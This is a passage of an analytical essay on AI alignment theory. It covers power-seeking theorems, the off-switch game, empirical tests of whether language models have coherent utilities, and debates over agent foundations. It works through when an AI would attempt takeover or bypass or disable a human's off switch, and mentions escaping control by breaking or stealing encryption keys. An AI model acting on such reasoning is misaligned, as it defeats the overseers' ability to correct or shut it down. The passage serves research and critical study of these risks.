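An agent with random goals is more likely to choose one option over another if the first lets it do everything the second does and more. If the first option extends what the agent can do in every direction, as a larger supply of money might, the agent is practically certain to choose it and will accept a small risk to get it. This supports part of Omohundro's list. Survival nearly always brings more power, because a surviving agent can act or do nothing, and doing nothing is a destroyed agent's only option.

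But most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no definition of power can rank every pair of options and still predict which one an agent with unknown goals is more likely to choose. His proof works with as few as three outcomes. One option lets the agent rule out one outcome and gives it a 50% chance of each of the other two. The other lets it pick a favourite and gives it a 60% chance of that outcome and a 20% chance of each of the others. The table gives the expected utility of each option for two kinds of agent.

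| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Pick a favourite |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please (two outcomes worth 1, one worth 0) | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Hard to please (one outcome worth 1, two worth 0) | 0.5 | 0.6 |

An agent that is easy to please wants the power to avoid disaster, and one that is hard to please wants the power to get the one thing it likes, so we can't predict which option an agent will choose without knowing something about its goals. Turner and colleagues' definition of power has a related weakness. It averages over goals, so a state can count as powerful because it helps greatly with a few of them, even if going there would be a detour for most.

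The difficulty shrinks when an agent has a chance of near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about nearly any outcome it wants with near certainty. Tarsney concludes that convergence predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining this much power than about agents in a world like ours, where even the most powerful people face rivals and seeking power is risky.

### How much power?

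Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, argues that none of this shows that AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree. The claim that power is useful for many goals is fairly modest. The argument for catastrophe depends on a much stronger claim, that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future. Thorstad has many uses for money but wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law. An agent could seek power in the theorems' sense to benefit humanity or save the whales.

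He makes three objections to Turner and colleagues' theorem. One is that it supports the wrong step of the argument. If AI systems resist shutdown, that helps explain why people might fail to stop a takeover attempt, but not why a system would make one. This objection is a little too quick, since an agent might try to take over so that nobody could shut it down. But the theorem does not show that avoiding shutdown requires a takeover, and Turner and colleagues only conjectured that optimal agents would gather resources at others' expense.

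Another objection is that the result depends on how the modeller counts outcomes. Thorstad imagines replacing the shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. In the small case, we could replace A with four states, one for each of four breeds of sheep. Four of the six outcomes are then in Dreamland, so two-thirds of rankings favour going there. If real agents behaved like this, developers could make them safe by adding enough harmless states. If a sensible agent would instead regard the four breeds as much the same, counting states is also a poor guide to what it would do about shutdown.

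This matters because a result that reverses when the modeller divides one state more finely is as fragile as the population equation that Levins declined to trust. A defender could count only differences that the agent might care about, but that would require an assumption about the agent's goals, which the theorem was supposed to avoid.

Thorstad's last objection is that shuffling an agent's values reveals little about how it will behave. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he only narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more arrangements of values that favour crime, but doesn't make him any more likely to commit one. Similarly, developers who train an AI system reasonably well may not need luck for it to accept shutdown.

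Thorstad had raised five challenges to such theorems in *What power seeking theorems do not show*, and Tarsney wrote partly in response to his work. Tarsney's point about near-absolute power is the best reply because it does not depend on counting outcomes or shuffling goals. Suppose an AI system expects to get 60% of what it wants by cooperating with people, 99% by taking control, and nothing if it tries to take control and fails. Whatever it wants, it does best to try if its chance of success is above about 61%. Thorstad can answer that the system may also dislike taking control. If it counts the attempt as a loss of 40 percentage points, it will not try even when success is certain.

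The disagreement is about how strong that dislike will be and whether developers can be sure of it before they deploy a very capable system. No theorem about random goals can settle this. Thorstad is right that the existing proofs do not establish the catastrophic claim. But Tarsney notes that even a 50% chance of the first superintelligent agent seeking power would be more than enough reason to worry, so critics have to do more than show that the outcome is uncertain.

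The agent's circumstances also matter. The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that AI systems may face hostile conditions, in which people constantly replace them with better models and frustrate most of their goals. If the system in the example expected to get only 20% of what it wants by cooperating, it would try to take control at the same 61% chance of success, even though it dislikes doing so. This strengthens the argument for convergence by assuming more about the world, whereas the original theorems were meant to assume as little as possible.

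### The off-switch game

The theorems about power take an agent's goal as fixed and known to the agent. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) changes that assumption by modelling a robot that wants whatever is best for a particular person but is unsure what that is. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her what it plans to do and wait. If it waits, she can let it go ahead or switch it off.

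Suppose the robot thinks its planned action has a 90% chance of being worth 10 to her and a 10% chance of being worth −20. Switching off is worth 0. She knows which case is true but makes the wrong choice with probability e.

| Robot's choice | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Act at once | 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 20 = 7 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
| Wait for a person who never errs | 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 0 = 9 |
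| Wait for a person who errs with probability e | 0.9 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.1 × 20 × e = 9 − 11e |

If she never errs, the robot gains 2 by waiting, because she stops the action exactly when it would do harm. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot facing a perfectly rational person never loses by waiting, and that it gains if it thinks its action could turn out either good or bad.

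The result survives some human error. Waiting is better than acting only while 9 − 11e is above 7, so e must be below 2/11, or about 18%. Of the 11 points in the error term, nine come from her stopping a good action and two from her allowing a bad one. In this example, excessive caution gives the robot much more reason to bypass her than carelessness does. Bypassing a person is sometimes right. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch.

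Deference also depends on the person's choice being informative. If she pressed the switch at random, the robot would have no reason to wait for her decision. It also doesn't need her if it can learn the same thing elsewhere. The original game leaves out other sources of information, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with access to them might disable its switch, investigate, and then decide for itself.

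*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) explores this by letting the person and the AI each see only part of the situation. The AI can always defer to a rational person who knows everything, but it has no incentive to defer if it sees everything she sees. Giving her more information can make the AI less likely to defer. For example, suppose she knows nothing about a building and approves whatever the AI proposes, so the AI loses nothing by asking her. If she gets a smoke alarm that sometimes goes off by mistake, she will sensibly refuse whenever it sounds. An AI that knows there is no fire then has a reason not to ask her.

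### When the robot rules out the truth

The most damaging change is to what the robot believes is possible. If a programmer forgets the bad case, the robot is certain that its action is worth 10. It expects 10 from acting and 10 × (1 − e) from waiting, so any chance of human error, however small, makes waiting worse than acting. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot that is certain what the person wants will wait only if the person never makes mistakes. The proof applies whether or not the robot's certainty is justified.

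The mistake also prevents the robot from learning. Suppose the person, who errs 5% of the time, presses the switch. A robot with the correct beliefs raises its estimate of the chance that its action is harmful from 10% to 68%, and prefers to stop. A robot that began by giving the bad case a chance of only 1 in 1,000 would still prefer to go ahead, but it would prefer to stop if three such people independently told it to. A robot that gave the bad case no chance at all would ignore any number of people, because it could explain every warning only as human error, a weakness that robust control shares.

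Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left misspecification to future work. Carey (2017) took it up the following year in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the broader theory behind the game.) Carey constructed scenarios in which errors in the reward function remove the incentive to follow shutdown commands. This is a serious problem for a safety measure, because people most need an off switch when they have made a mistake in designing the system.

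Carey argued for systems that would obey under weaker assumptions. For instance, obedience might depend on one small, verified part of the program being correct, instead of on everything the system believes about human values. But he found problems with simple ways of doing this.

Making the robot as uncertain as possible doesn't solve the problem, because a very uncertain robot waits for approval so often that it is not much use. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions available to the robot. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes their result as a fine balance between a robot too certain to obey and one too uncertain to be useful.

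Another approach is to change the axioms. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models shutdown as a similar game in which the person sends an explicit command. A well-designed robot should obey the command, not block the switch or cause its own shutdown, and otherwise do its job. The proposal combines uncertainty with incomplete preferences, which violate the completeness axiom, and with utilities that let some things matter infinitely more than others, which violate the continuity axiom.

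The table separates the assumptions each result needs from those it can do without.

| Result | Assumptions it needs | Assumptions it survives without |
|---|---|---|
| Most goals favour keeping options open (Turner and colleagues) | A patient agent; goals that training does not steer towards one outcome; a meaningful way to count outcomes; a low cost | Optimal choices; equally likely rankings |
| Near-absolute power appeals to almost any expected-utility maximizer (Tarsney) | Utility that depends only on outcomes; a good chance of success; a low cost | Random goals; a way to count outcomes |
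| Many AI systems would pursue power to a catastrophic degree (disputed by Thorstad) | Too little aversion to taking control; a good chance of success; much to gain compared with cooperating | A survival instinct |
| A robot unsure of its goal lets a person switch it off (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | Some belief that it could be wrong; a person who seldom errs and knows something it does not | A flawless person |
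| A robot certain that its action is good bypasses a fallible person (Hadfield-Menell and colleagues) | The ability to bypass her at little cost | A survival instinct; correct beliefs about what she wants |

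## Do real AI systems behave like the idealized agents?

Most of the theorems about power start from an agent that maximizes expected utility. Since 2025, researchers have tested how closely language models fit this description, usually by asking a model to choose between many pairs of options and checking whether one utility function could account for its answers. A model can fail these tests only because the researchers fix the options in advance and require each one to keep the same value in every comparison. Without those restrictions, some utility function would fit even Rohin Shah's twitching robot. When the researchers write that a model prefers something, they mean that it tends to choose it, not that it feels anything.

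### Choosing between outcomes

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) ran the best-known of these tests in *Utility Engineering*. They compiled 500 short descriptions of possible events, from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property, and asked 23 language models which of two they would prefer. They asked each question with the options in both orders, since models often pick whichever comes first. They then estimated the utilities that best fitted each model's answers, allowing for some random variation.

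In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Choosing by coin toss would produce cycles in 25% of them, because two of the eight possible results of three comparisons are cycles.

An expected-utility maximizer values a gamble at the probability-weighted average of its outcomes' utilities. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models came closer to this rule, even when the models had to judge the odds themselves, as with the result of an election. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a burning museum, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

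Mazeika and colleagues also found that more capable models were more opposed to having their preferences reversed in the future, as Steve Omohundro would have predicted. But these models were also more opposed to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power, the kind of aversion Thorstad's objection relies on. Answers to hypothetical questions are weak evidence for either tendency, and Mazeika and colleagues note that the first result does not show that current models actively resist changes to their values.

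One model, GPT-4o, also departed from the textbook by discounting delayed money hyperbolically, as people tend to. Someone who discounts this way may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. She will then change her mind as the date approaches, so she does not plan like an agent with one fixed utility function.

### Doing the chosen task

In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had each of 20 models from ten companies start work on whichever task it chose, because a hypothetical choice has no consequences for the model. In one experiment, models chose between a job and a version of it twice as long. They were usually more likely to pick the short version when the job was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as inventing metaphors. In another experiment, models chose which of two questions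 to answer, and all 20 tended to avoid questions whose honest answer would be unwelcome.

These tendencies are steady, and nobody would have guessed them from the models' instructions to be helpful. They are also narrow, so a model's dislike of sorting words is weak evidence of what it would do with a large budget or a chance to avoid shutdown.

### Consistent about money

The strongest evidence of consistency comes from choices between investments. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, Buchanan and Foster (2026) asked twelve models to choose between portfolios described by their expected return and standard deviation, a measure of risk. One option might be a 5% return with a 10% standard deviation, and the other a 12% return with a 20% standard deviation. The models had to answer with a single letter, without reasoning first.

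When a model preferred A to B and B to C, it nearly always preferred A to C. Buchanan and Foster give a range of 95.7% to 100% across models, though their results table also lists 85.7% for Claude 4.5 Haiku. Choosing at random in the last comparison would score 50%. On average, no model favoured a portfolio with both a lower return and a higher risk. For the seven models whose internal scores Buchanan and Foster could read, a simple formula, return minus a penalty for risk, explained 89% to 98% of the variation in how strongly the model preferred one portfolio to the other.

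The models did much worse on the independence of irrelevant alternatives. This condition requires that adding a third option plainly worse than A and B leave the odds of choosing A over B unchanged, and it is different from the independence axiom of expected utility theory. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored from 0.122, which means the odds shifted by a factor of about 15, to 0.920, which means they shifted by about 17%. Position also affected the models' choices. When both portfolios were identical, nine of the twelve models overwhelmingly favoured one of the letters. Buchanan and Foster cancelled out this bias before testing transitivity.

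They point out that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable even though their strength is not, so the extra option changes the decision only when A and B are nearly equal. That is a fair defence, but transitivity is easy to satisfy in this task, because any fixed formula that turns two numbers into a score will rank portfolios without cycles. Most decisions that people might hand to an AI system are not described by just two numbers.

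### Asking for amounts

Expected utility depends on how much better one outcome is than another, so a consistent ranking is not enough. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) tested whether models' judgments of amounts are consistent with each other. They gave six models a description of what a person wanted from a flight, an apartment or a hotel, and asked for dollar figures in two ways.

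Suppose a model estimates that a person would pay at most $300 for one flight and $400 for another. The first costs $250 and the second $320, so the prices are $50 and $80 below those limits. Researchers then ask the model how much the second price would have to change to make the person indifferent between the flights. It should rise by $30. If the model instead answers $60, no single set of dollar values can reproduce all three answers.

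Ford and colleagues found large inconsistencies in all three settings, especially between the two ways of asking. They had repeated each question and averaged the replies, so random variation could not explain the inconsistencies. They concluded that a single utility function cannot faithfully summarise the judgments.

The result has limits. The models were estimating another person's preferences rather than expressing their own, and the test assumes that each extra dollar of price reduces value by exactly a dollar. People also contradict themselves when asked to value the same things in different ways. But companies are starting to build assistants that turn such estimates into a utility function and act on it, and the inconsistency matters for those assistants whatever its cause.

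An expected-utility maximizer also needs consistent probabilities. Suppose a model puts the chance of rain at 30%, and the chance that a match is cancelled at 80% if it rains and 10% if it doesn't. The overall chance of cancellation must be 31%. *Latent Coherence* (2026) checked whether leading models follow this rule, known as the law of total probability. Their probabilities for the possible states nearly always added up to one, but failures came when a model had to combine those states into one overall probability. Calculating that probability from the model's own component probabilities gave a result closer to the truth than the model's direct answer in only 39% to 49% of cases.

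### One ranking or several?

When a model's choices do form cycles, the usual explanation is that it has one ranking but answers with some randomness. In *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026) tested this explanation on seven models. Each model compared every pair of items within each of four 50-item lists. Two of the comparisons, American cities by population and isotopes by half-life, had right answers. For the other two lists, the model had to say which joke was funnier and which of two people a runaway car should hit.

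Suppose a model's inconsistencies came only from independent random errors around a single ranking. If it picked A over B 70% of the time and B over C 80% of the time, it should pick A over C at least 80% of the time. In nearly every combination of model and task, the models broke this rule more than such errors could explain. They still broke it when the researchers kept the wording and order of the options fixed. GPT-OSS 20B, for example, chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, and the executive rather than an old woman, but strongly favoured sacrificing the old woman rather than the athlete.

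Chawla, Thompson and Young propose that a model has several rankings and in effect draws one of them for each answer. Each ranking is consistent, but together they can produce a cycle, as the majority preferences of the three groups of raters did. This account often predicted unseen choices better than a single ranking did. DeepSeek-R1 14B needed nearly five rankings for the moral dilemmas. Gemma 4 31B needed only one for the dilemmas but about three for the jokes.

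Some of the rankings may only be different ways of guessing, rather than sets of values that the model learned from different people. OLMo 3 7B needed nearly five rankings for the populations of cities, which don't depend on values. In eight of the 28 combinations, using more than one ranking did not improve the fit. Yet the models failed the earlier test almost everywhere, so something other than multiple rankings must be causing part of the inconsistency.

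Wasson, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Do large language models rank moral values?*, found less support for the idea of several rankings. They asked five models, again without reasoning, which of two wrongs was worse. The wrongs fell into seven kinds, such as unfairness, disloyalty and physical harm. Each model received twelve sets of comparisons, one for each combination of six severity levels and two orders of presentation.

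| What the choices had to fit | Sets that passed, out of 60 |
|---|---|
| One ranking, followed at least half the time in every pair | 36 (60%) |
| One ranking, followed at least 90% of the time in every pair | 8 (13%) |
| A mixture of several rankings | 13 (22%) |

The model passed the first test in 60% of sets, far more often than by chance. Seven kinds of wrong make 21 pairs, and deciding each pair by coin toss would produce a consistent ranking only about once in 400 attempts. But reversing the order of the two options changed the ranking, or the way the model's choices failed to form one, in 26 of 30 cases. A model that simply favours the first option can even produce a perfectly consistent ranking by accident, if the pairs follow a regular order.

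Averaging hid all this: when Wasson and colleagues pooled each model's twelve sets, four of the five models appeared to have a tidy moral ranking, nearly the same one in each case. For at least three of those models, the pooled ranking matched none of the individual sets. This may explain part of the disagreement with Chawla and colleagues, who drew on answers from several wordings and both orders. It also complicates the result of Mazeika and colleagues, who averaged over orders too. Their utilities describe a model's average answer, which may differ from the single answer a person gets when asking for advice with the options in one order.

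### Preferences that do not motivate

Even a perfectly consistent set of choices might not reveal what a system will work for. Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested this in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.5. They first repeated the usual procedure, in which each model chose between pairs of outcomes, such as saving a number of lives in one country or another, or adopting one policy or another. Utilities fitted to some of the choices predicted the rest with 94.4% accuracy on average, and at least 88.9% for every model and subject. By the standard of the earlier studies, the models had coherent preferences.

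Zhou and Ackerman then asked each model to write an essay, an abstract for a grant proposal, a report on a technical failure or a translation, as an entry in a competition. They told the model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome. The two versions of the task differed only in whether that outcome came from the top or bottom third of the model's own ranking. Three AI judges, who could not see which outcome was at stake, compared the two entries in both orders and voted on which was better.

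If the utilities worked as incentives, the entries written for a favoured outcome should have won clearly more than half the time. Across 8,400 pairs, they won 51.2%, which is indistinguishable from chance. The researchers also checked each of the 28 combinations of model and task separately and found no reliable effect in any of them.

This null result could simply mean that the judges were poor or that the models were already doing their best. Zhou and Ackerman varied other parts of the prompt to rule out these explanations.

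| Difference between the two prompts | How often the first version won | Combinations with a reliable improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Favoured outcome against disfavoured outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
| Urged to make a special effort against not urged | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| Called "world-class" against called "skilled" | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |
| Harmful cause against no cause | 40.5% | Not applicable; quality fell |

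So the models could write better entries, and the judges could tell the difference. The last row also shows that the models took the sponsor into account, because they wrote worse entries when winning would fund something harmful. But each model's own ranking of outcomes had no effect on how well it wrote.

The experiment leaves open whether anything could motivate a model. A system might reasonably doubt that the sponsor exists, and developers train models to avoid helping with harm, so the response to harmful causes may be a trained habit rather than a judgment about consequences. But an expected-utility maximizer that cared about the outcomes and took the offer seriously would try harder for the ones it ranked higher. The fitted utilities were highly accurate within the choice task but had very little external validity.

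Choices that resemble the behaviour in question may work better. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from a model's choices between actions with uncertain results. The inferred preferences described the model's later actions much better than its stated preferences did, but this does not establish that they carry over to a different kind of task. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) recommends using such tests to diagnose a trained system, not as evidence that it has a stable utility function.

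### How AI systems fail

A system that pursues the wrong goal should go wrong in much the same way each time, whereas a confused one should go wrong differently each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, used this idea to study mistakes instead of preferences. They asked a model the same question many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers differ from one another:

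error = bias² + variance

Suppose a question has four possible answers, A to D, and A is right. We write each answer as a list of four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and a 0 for each of the others. A right answer has an error of 0, and a wrong one has an error of 2 because its list differs from the correct list by one in two places. The table shows four models that each answer the question ten times.

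| Ten answers | Average error | Bias² | Variance | Share of error from variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B ten times | 2.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | 0% |
| A four times, B six times | 1.20 | 0.72 | 0.48 | 40% |
| A four times, B, C and D twice each | 1.20 | 0.48 | 0.72 | 60% |
| A nine times, B once | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.18 | 90% |

The bias in the second row is calculated from the average of the ten lists, which is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. The right answer has 1 and 0, so the squared gaps are 0.36 each, or 0.72 in total. The model in the third row is right just as often, but its mistakes are scattered, so more of its error is variance. Hägele and colleagues call the last column error-incoherence. It measures what kind of mistakes a model makes, not how many, which is why the best model in the table can have the highest score.

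They tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on multiple-choice questions about science and general knowledge, programming tasks, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model responds to being disconnected. They generally collected at least 30 answers to each question. The table uses a simpler measure of distance than their main results do, but the two measures gave similar results.

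The clearest finding was that the longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the larger the share of its error that came from variance. Harder questions take longer, so difficulty could explain this. Hägele and colleagues therefore compared a model's shorter and longer attempts at the same question. The longer attempts were about as accurate, but their errors were considerably less consistent.

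The results on scale were mixed. As the Qwen3 models grew, their errors became more consistent on easy questions, but on the hardest ones consistency stayed the same or fell slightly. In a separate experiment, the researchers trained small networks to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped surface. Larger networks made smaller errors, but their systematic error (bias) fell faster than their inconsistency (variance).

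Hägele and colleagues conclude that future failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody intended. But they add that if developers mistakenly train a very capable system on the wrong objective, it could pursue that objective consistently, and bias would then make up most of the error.

### What inconsistent errors can show

Soon after the study appeared, *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that its measure has little to do with coherence in the ordinary sense. Under that measure, a broken model that always gives the same wrong answer is perfectly coherent, like the first row of the table, while a superhuman system that almost never fails could be very incoherent if its few errors are random. The post also argued that in most of the experiments, larger models were either more consistent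 than smaller ones or equally consistent.

In the replies to the post, one member of the research team accepted part of this criticism, writing that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and that some of the claims about alignment went too far. Another apologised for sloppy writing in the accompanying blog post but defended the paper, arguing that although the effect of scale is complicated, the effect of task length is very robust. The same researcher also argued that a model whose unintended behaviour varies between attempts is less dangerous than one that fails the same way everywhere.

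Critics also question how to interpret the effect of length. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that for many questions, a long chain of plausible reasoning can justify more of the possible answers than a short one can. The questions themselves would then make answers vary more in longer attempts, whatever model was answering. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

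The most serious limitation is that a test question gives a model little opportunity to pursue a goal of its own. If it answers a physics question wrongly in the same way 30 times, it probably has a misconception, not a hidden goal. We learn just as little from random mistakes about physics about how the model would act if it had a goal its developers did not share. The method is also hard to apply to open-ended goals, as Hägele and colleagues acknowledge, because measuring bias requires a known right answer. The study is therefore good evidence that long tasks produce erratic failures, but weak evidence against consistent pursuit of a bad goal.

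### Is the fit improving?

The best evidence of a trend towards the ideal comes from comparing weak models with strong ones. Mazeika and colleagues found fewer cycles in more capable models, and Wang and colleagues found the same when models had to do the task they chose. When the tasks were questions to answer, the correlation between capability and cycles was −0.67, where −1 would be a perfect relationship. But a model that often picks whichever option comes first will produce cycles even if its preferences aren't cyclical. When Wang and colleagues left out the six models with the strongest bias towards the first option, the correlation weakened to −0.60, and a correlation based only on the models' rank order was no longer statistically significant. For professional tasks, such as those of an accountant or an estate agent, a similar exclusion left a correlation of only −0.25, which could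 easily be due to chance.

Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, since a cycle is incoherent whatever causes it. That is the right choice for judging whether someone could exploit a model. But part of the trend may only reflect that more capable models read menus more carefully, not that their values are more orderly.

Whether a model reasons before answering may matter more than its size. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2026) tested models on the four axioms of expected utility, and the models that reasoned first satisfied them more often. With reasoning switched on, a small Qwen3 model accepted a gamble almost exactly when the gamble's expected value exceeded the sure alternative. But the same model strongly preferred a known 50% chance of winning to an unknown chance, even though nothing in the question suggested that the unknown chance was worse.

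*Incoherent Values?* (2026) gave models graded versions of the same statement and checked whether their preferences rose or fell steadily with the grade, as consistent values would require. They often did not. The smallest model with reasoning scored 58.2%, while two larger versions without it scored 54.1% and 41.3%. Reasoning does not always help, though. In *Latent Coherence*'s test of probabilities, the two most coherent models had reasoned the least.

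Newer models have overtaken nearly all of those in these studies. Hägele and colleagues did their research in the summer of 2025, and the studies of portfolios and moral wrongs used models without reasoning. Tak and colleagues' results suggest that the same models would do better with it. The failures may therefore be less common now, but the successes are also out of date, and a trend across small and medium models may not continue to much stronger ones.

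On present evidence, the ideal fits best where a model ranks a fixed list of clearly described options, above all when each option can be reduced to a few numbers. In such tasks the trend is at least partly towards the ideal. It fits poorly where a model must attach amounts to its preferences, or weigh moral wrongs consistently regardless of which comes first. Neither case shows a clear trend yet. The theorems about power depend most on the claim that a system will steer towards the outcomes it ranks highly, whatever task it is doing. Zhou and Ackerman came closest to testing that claim, and the seven models failed. But their test lasted for one piece of writing, and developers now want systems that can work towards a goal for days.

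## Where does the comparison between economies and AI hold, and where does it fail?

Economists have only one economy to study and can't rerun its history, so they can't test a theory of financial crises as thoroughly as Zhou and Ackerman tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they rank highly. A comparable test would need thousands of copies of the American economy, with the government rescuing Lehman Brothers in half of them and letting it fail in the rest.

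Hardly anyone has compared the two fields directly, so most of the arguments for and against the comparison come from people who had only one of them in mind. The economists who argued about DSGE models, for example, were not thinking about AI. *DSGE as a Structured World Model* (2026) discusses both, but it is about teaching AI systems to predict economies, not about alignment.

### One economy and many copies

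A researcher can start two copies of an AI system from the same state, change one sentence of the prompt and compare the results. She can repeat this until chance is no longer a plausible explanation, then run the test again with part of the network disabled. Economists cannot run such experiments on a country. In 2008 and 2009, banks failed, central banks cut interest rates and governments raised spending within months of one another, so the effects of each are hard to separate. This is one reason Krugman and Cochrane could go on disagreeing about whether deficit spending helps.

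Economists can study past crises, using data from Argentina, Asia and the 1930s. Alignment theory's most serious warnings are about systems far more capable than today's, so alignment researchers have no past cases to study. They can learn a lot about a current model by running it a thousand times, but that model is still only one case from which to predict how its successors will behave. A commenter on *Agent foundations reminds me of continental philosophy* concluded that nobody can do empirical work on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, until it exists.

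### Is agent foundations testable?

Researchers have argued about this most directly in connection with agent foundations, the mathematical and philosophical study of what agents are, which grew up around MIRI. In *Agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2025) explained that a researcher in the field might run no experiments because powerful agents don't exist, building one to experiment on would be too dangerous, and today's AI models don't display what the field is trying to understand. Altair also thinks researchers already have enough information about agents and lack only understanding. The post compares the field to computability theory, the study of what any computer could calculate, much of which people worked out on paper. It also mentions the nuclear physicists who got the first chain reactions mostly right on the first try.

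In the highest-rated reply, an anonymous commenter objected that only testing against reality can distinguish a mathematical model that captures agents from the many similar ones that don't. The commenter argued that people remember the pure mathematics that turned out to be useful and forget the rest, and that computation may be a rare example of an intuitive idea with a neat definition. The commenter added that humans and current AI models are agents of a sort, so a good theory should apply to them. Another commenter answered that thinking alone had produced many of science's basic concepts, including Einstein's account of simultaneity, and that most experiments also produce nothing useful.

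The nuclear example supports the critic more than it supports Altair. Before Enrico Fermi's team achieved the first sustained chain reaction in 1942, it had built about thirty smaller piles of uranium and graphite that could not sustain one. Fermi needed both his theory and measurements from these weaker systems to calculate how large a working pile had to be.

Another commenter, Nate Showell, compared agent foundations to string theory, which tries to explain all particles and forces but would show its distinctive effects only at energies far beyond the reach of any accelerator. In Showell's view, both fields choose subjects that nobody can test, and use observations mainly as data to fit their theories to. Altair called this a misconception and described the goal as a theory that "can make testable predictions about current and near-future systems". Showell replied that the criticism concerned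 the field's method, not its goal, and asked to see the predictions. Elsewhere in the discussion, Altair said that more than three years of work had not yet produced a theory definite enough to check, and that doing so might take a few more years.

Showell's comparison is too pessimistic about what is possible. AI systems are becoming more like the agents alignment theorists describe, whereas accelerators are not getting much closer to the energies string theorists care about. But Altair's reply is hard to reconcile with the original post. If the finished theory will make predictions about current systems, experiments on those systems could already help researchers choose between competing definitions. Macroeconomists were well ahead in this kind of testing, since Edge and Gürkaynak could put real data into a DSGE model and find out how badly it forecast.

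Cole Wyeth, who co-wrote the paper about AIXI and silent programs, gave as an example of a successful prediction his expectation that language models would predict reasonably well in the way AIXI does, even without special training. An experiment found that they did, though he called the evidence very loose. It also supports only AIXI's account of how an intelligent system predicts, while the warnings about AIXI come from how it chooses actions.

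### Can a warning be an artefact?

Many of alignment theory's models include catastrophe, unlike the macroeconomic models of 2008, which left it out, so their users felt reassured. In *Modeling versus Implementation*, Wyeth uses AIXI as a model of a very intelligent agent pursuing reward, and concludes that such an agent would probably seize control of whatever produces the reward. He is fairly comfortable using abstract models to predict why a plan for aligning AI will fail. Using them to conclude that a plan will work is harder, because the model has to remain accurate as the system becomes vastly more intelligent. A superintelligent agent would also pursue its goal so forcefully that an almost correct goal would not be good enough.

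A safety plan has to work in every situation that arises, so one failure is enough to refute it, but even many successes don't prove it. Showing that a system is safe is therefore harder than showing that it is unsafe. Before 2008, many economists used models to conclude that the economy was safe, but those models could not support that conclusion.

But a plan's failure in a model counts against it only if the plan could fail the same way in reality. Suppose developers encrypt the file containing an AI system with a 128-bit key, so that the system cannot copy itself to another computer. A theorist who modelled the system as AIXI, which has unlimited computation, would conclude that encryption is useless because the system could try every key. A machine that tried a trillion keys a second would need about ten billion billion years to try them all. This objection to encryption therefore depends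 entirely on the assumption of unlimited computation, though a real system might still steal the key or find a flaw in the cipher.

The warning about seizing the reward depends on a different assumption, that the agent plans to maximize its future reward. Wyeth notes, much as Turner did, that standard reinforcement learning does not work this way. Kuorikoski and colleagues would call this assumption substantial. It may be true of some future systems, but theorists have to show that it is, and they cannot use AIXI to do so because it leaves out training.

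Defenders of such models can reply that a false alarm does less harm than false reassurance. A needless precaution wastes money and time, but a loss of control over AI might be permanent. As in the choice between policies A and B, a small chance of a very large loss can be enough to justify a precaution. This is a good reason to act on a warning before anyone has confirmed it, but it isn't evidence that the warning is true. False alarms can also take up years that researchers could have spent on real dangers.

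A warning that is the same in every case is also of limited use, as was the constant reassurance from the pre-crisis economic models. If AIXI would seek power whatever rewards its creators chose, that may be a good argument against building anything like AIXI, but it cannot help developers choose between two sets of rewards.

In the replies to Wyeth, Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on alignment theory, proposed a scale for how closely a theory matches the system it is about.

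| What the theory describes | How the real system relates to it |
|---|---|
| The exact algorithm | Software can check the proofs against the code itself |
| An algorithm that is feasible in principle but impractical | The code is very close in concept, with good arguments that the differences do not affect safety |
| An ideal algorithm that inspired the real one | Shortcuts that nobody has proved safe do much of the work |
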